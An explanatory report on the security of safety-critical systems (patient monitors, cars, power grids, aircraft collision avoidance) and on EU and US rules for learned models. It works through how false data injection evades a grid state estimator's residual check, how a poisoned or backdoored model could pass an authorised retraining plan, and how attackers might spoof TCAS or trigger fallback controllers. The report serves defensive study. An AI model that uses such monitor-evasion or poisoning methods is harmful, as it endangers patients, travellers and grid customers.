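Some safety measures also protect against attacks. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, whether the pump has failed or an intruder has taken control of it.

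### Medicine

In January 2025, US agencies warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that other companies also sell under their own names. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* describes a built-in function that might let an outsider run code on the monitor and change its settings. "Backdoor" here means a hidden way into a program, not a trigger learned by a poisoned model. The security company Claroty later argued that the function was more likely careless design than a deliberate backdoor, but the monitors were vulnerable either way.

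CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* recommended taking the monitors off the network or, if that was impossible, blocking certain internet addresses. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* told technical staff to use only local monitoring, and told doctors and nurses to look for differences between the displayed values and the patient's actual condition. Disconnecting the monitors removes the attacker's access, but also the central display on which one nurse can watch many patients. According to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*, the FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. For a hospital with too few nurses, disconnecting the monitors could have been more dangerous than leaving them connected.

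The monitor went on sale around 2005 and received US clearance in 2011, according to Englert's trade article on medical equipment. Section 524B of the US device law, which sets cybersecurity requirements, is much newer and applies when a manufacturer submits a device for authorisation. The manufacturer must supply a component list and a plan for handling vulnerabilities. It must also provide patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The requirements cover devices with software that can connect to the internet, and the FDA includes those with only a USB port.

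Unlike most security patches, a new version of a learned model can require a new authorisation. To avoid seeking one for every retraining, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further submissions. An earlier version of the guidance shows that FDA also allows plans for models that update automatically.

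A manufacturer could plan to retrain a sepsis model every month and set a minimum accuracy for each new version. The plan might not cover an emergency repair that removes a poisoned notes model or changes the inputs, so the manufacturer should include likely repairs from the start. A version with a backdoor could also meet the minimum accuracy and reach patients under the authorised plan.

FDA's 2026 security guidance lists algorithm changes among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided that the software's structure and connections stay the same. Retraining a model on false records could fit that description. In practice, FDA reviewers seem to be stricter. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reports a dramatic increase in questions about topics such as data poisoning. FDA's broader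 guidance on AI devices has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency lists the final version among its lower-priority plans.

### Road vehicles

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a USB stick with the patch. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the attack's route through its network, which protected owners who never installed the patch. The attack used ordinary software flaws and no machine learning.

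UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in the EU and many other countries. Manufacturers must assess threats throughout a vehicle's life, monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires a car to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails. If installing an update on the road could be dangerous, the manufacturer must prevent anyone from driving the car during the update. In the EU, both regulations have applied to all new cars since July 2024, but millions of older cars will stay on the road for years.

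ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry out the security work. Like the US medical guidance, it has developers assess how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do, instead of estimating its frequency from past accidents. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of learned components, including the choice of training data and errors by the finished model. It mainly concerns unintended failures, so developers need both documents.

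Neither UN regulation sets a minimum score against adversarial examples. If a printed poster makes a car display a false speed limit, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the manufacturer has to retrain the model or have the car check signs against a map. It then has to show that the new version recognises genuine signs at least as well as before.

### Power and industry

Grid operators do not measure every quantity they need. A program called a state estimator calculates the state of the grid from more measurements than it needs, and uses the surplus to detect faulty meters. In a simplified model, the measurements $z$ depend on the unknown state $x$ through a known matrix $H$, which describes the layout of the grid. The program finds the estimate $\hat x$ that best fits the measurements, then checks the remaining differences, $z-H\hat x$, because large differences suggest a faulty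 meter.

In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how an attacker can pass this check. The attacker chooses a false shift $c$ in the state and adds $Hc$ to the measurements. The new estimate is $\hat x+c$, and the differences do not change:

$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)=z-H\hat x.$$

Suppose three meters measure the power on one line and show 100, 101 and 99 megawatts. The estimate is their average, 100. If an attacker raises only the first reading by 30, the estimate becomes 110, but the readings differ from it by 20, −9 and −11, so the error is detectable. If the attacker raises all three by 30, the estimate becomes 130 and the differences are still 0, 1 and −1. The operator might then cut production for an overload that does not exist.

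The attacker must know enough about the grid's layout and control a suitable group of meters. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, and no publicly confirmed blackout has resulted from it. In this example, one meter the attacker cannot change would expose the attack. In general, the operator has to protect at least as many measurements as there are unknown quantities, which can mean hundreds in a large grid.

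Under IEC 62443, operators divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them and choose one of four security levels for each zone. The lowest level is meant to protect against accidental or casual misuse, and the highest against attackers with extensive resources. Dividing the plant this way limits how many meters an intruder can reach, but the standard was not written for learned models, which some industrial intrusion detectors contain, as Chen and Babar point out.

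In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and several partners, including the BSI, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies want operators to use AI there only if its benefits outweigh its risks, to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for the model's failure. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. In November 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner asked manufacturers and operators to keep operational technology off the internet, or to protect it properly if it has to be there, according to dpa-AFX.

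### Aviation

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if they come too close. In *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to make a real TCAS device display aircraft that did not exist and issue false instructions. CISA confirmed the flaws in January 2025 but considered an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. It had no remedy for the false aircraft. The weakness is in a radio standard that aircraft worldwide share, so one manufacturer cannot replace it alone.

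TCAS follows written rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on guidance for learned systems and proposed its first detailed version in November 2025. EASA sorts applications by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 a person and the system work as a team, and at Level 3 the system acts largely by itself. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2.

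EASA wants developers to define the conditions in which a model may operate, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the model works on new data from the same conditions. These steps help with unusual weather or a badly chosen data set, but they give less assurance against an attacker, who can look for failures within the approved conditions. Separate EU rules require airlines and other aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety, but they include no method for testing a model against manipulated inputs.

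### European laws and their dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Providers must protect them against outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers can use backup plans to help make the systems robust. If a model keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as training data.

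The Act sets no numerical limits, so it is unclear whether a sepsis model that withstands 60% of attacks in a test is secure enough. Technical standards will have to supply most of the detail. The Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through later changes to the laws that govern them.

Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, has its own timetable.

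| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining duties, including secure design and security updates, usually for at least five years |
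| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU product law, such as many medical devices |

Under the reporting duty, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA, so hospitals may still have to wait for a public warning.

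The Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aircraft that have their own EU rules. It can help a hospital with network equipment and commercial software for its cluster, but not directly with its monitors. Five years of updates would cover only a small part of a grid controller's life, although manufacturers have to offer longer support if they expect customers to use the product longer.

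### Fallback controllers and limits on commands

Engineers cannot prove that a large model will always be right, but they can limit the effects of its errors. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a system in which a complex controller normally runs a machine while a simple, thoroughly checked one stands by. A monitor checks each command and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from.

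For a car that travels at speed $v$, reacts after time $t$ and can brake at a rate $b$, the distance to a stationary obstacle must be at least

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A car travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, needs about 43 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the learned planner would maintain that speed with an obstacle 43 metres away, a simple controller brakes instead. Engineers can check this rule completely, and it works regardless of how an attacker has manipulated the planner's inputs or training data.

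The rule depends on a correct distance, though. If an attack hides the obstacle from the only LiDAR, the vehicle will hit it under either controller. If the attack makes the LiDAR detect an obstacle that does not exist, the fallback will brake hard in front of following traffic. An attacker may prefer to trigger the fallback because engineers designed it to override everything else.

Attackers can also target the fallback system. In 2017 intruders used malware called Triton to reach the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A mistake in their code apparently caused the controllers to shut the plant down safely, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A fallback that shares a network and passwords with the model adds little protection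 against an intruder.

Some systems have no safe state to return to. A car can stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. In the hospital, a simple rule based on blood pressure and temperature can replace the sepsis model, but it recognises fewer cases in time. If the model recognises 85 of 100 cases in time and the rule only 65, an attacker who keeps the model switched off during 50 cases causes ten additional late diagnoses without changing any of its scores.

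Independent sensors make deception harder. If a controller uses the middle value of three measurements, an attacker who controls one sensor cannot push the result outside the range of the other two readings. An attacker who controls two sensors can defeat this protection. Sensors that work in different ways and come from different manufacturers are less likely to share a flaw, but they cost more and their readings differ more often, so the system has to tolerate larger differences.

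Engineers can also **limit what a model may command**. Suppose a learned controller for an insulin pump can deliver between 0 and 2 units an hour, and a patient needs 1. An attacker who controls the model for three hours can deliver 3 units too many. If separate hardware also limits the total to 4 units in any three hours, the excess falls to 1 unit. The same limit would block a correct dose for a patient who suddenly needs 5 units, so someone must be able to override it, and an attacker could then try to persuade that person to do so.

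### Human confirmation under time pressure

Many rules and guidelines call for a person to confirm important decisions, but people often have too little time to do so. A car on a motorway at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, the car travels 150 metres in that time.

People also get used to a system that is nearly always right. A doctor who has approved 990 sensible recommendations in a row is unlikely to study the next one with full attention. The AI Act calls this tendency automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who supervise them can remain aware of it. But being aware of the bias does not give staff on a busy ward more time to check each recommendation.

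Having a person confirm a model's recommendation helps little if that person sees the same false data as the model. If an attacker has lowered a patient's recorded lactate value, a doctor who checks the screen will find the low sepsis score convincing. If an attack silences an alarm, there is no recommendation to reject. The advice on the Contec monitors avoids this problem because the nurse checks the patient directly and so gets information that the attacker cannot edit.

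Aviation has deliberately reduced pilots' discretion over collision warnings. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew obeyed its collision avoidance system (TCAS) and the other followed a controller's contrary instruction. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Pilots now learn to follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees, and to react within about five seconds. This makes ordinary flights safer, but it would also make a false TCAS instruction from an attacker more effective.

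Human checks are more useful where a decision can wait. Before a retrained sepsis model goes into service, two specialists can spend a day comparing its scores with the original laboratory results. After the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off about 225,000 customers, operators restored power within hours by sending staff to the substations to close the switches by hand. They could do this because the switches still worked without the control computers and enough people knew how to operate them.
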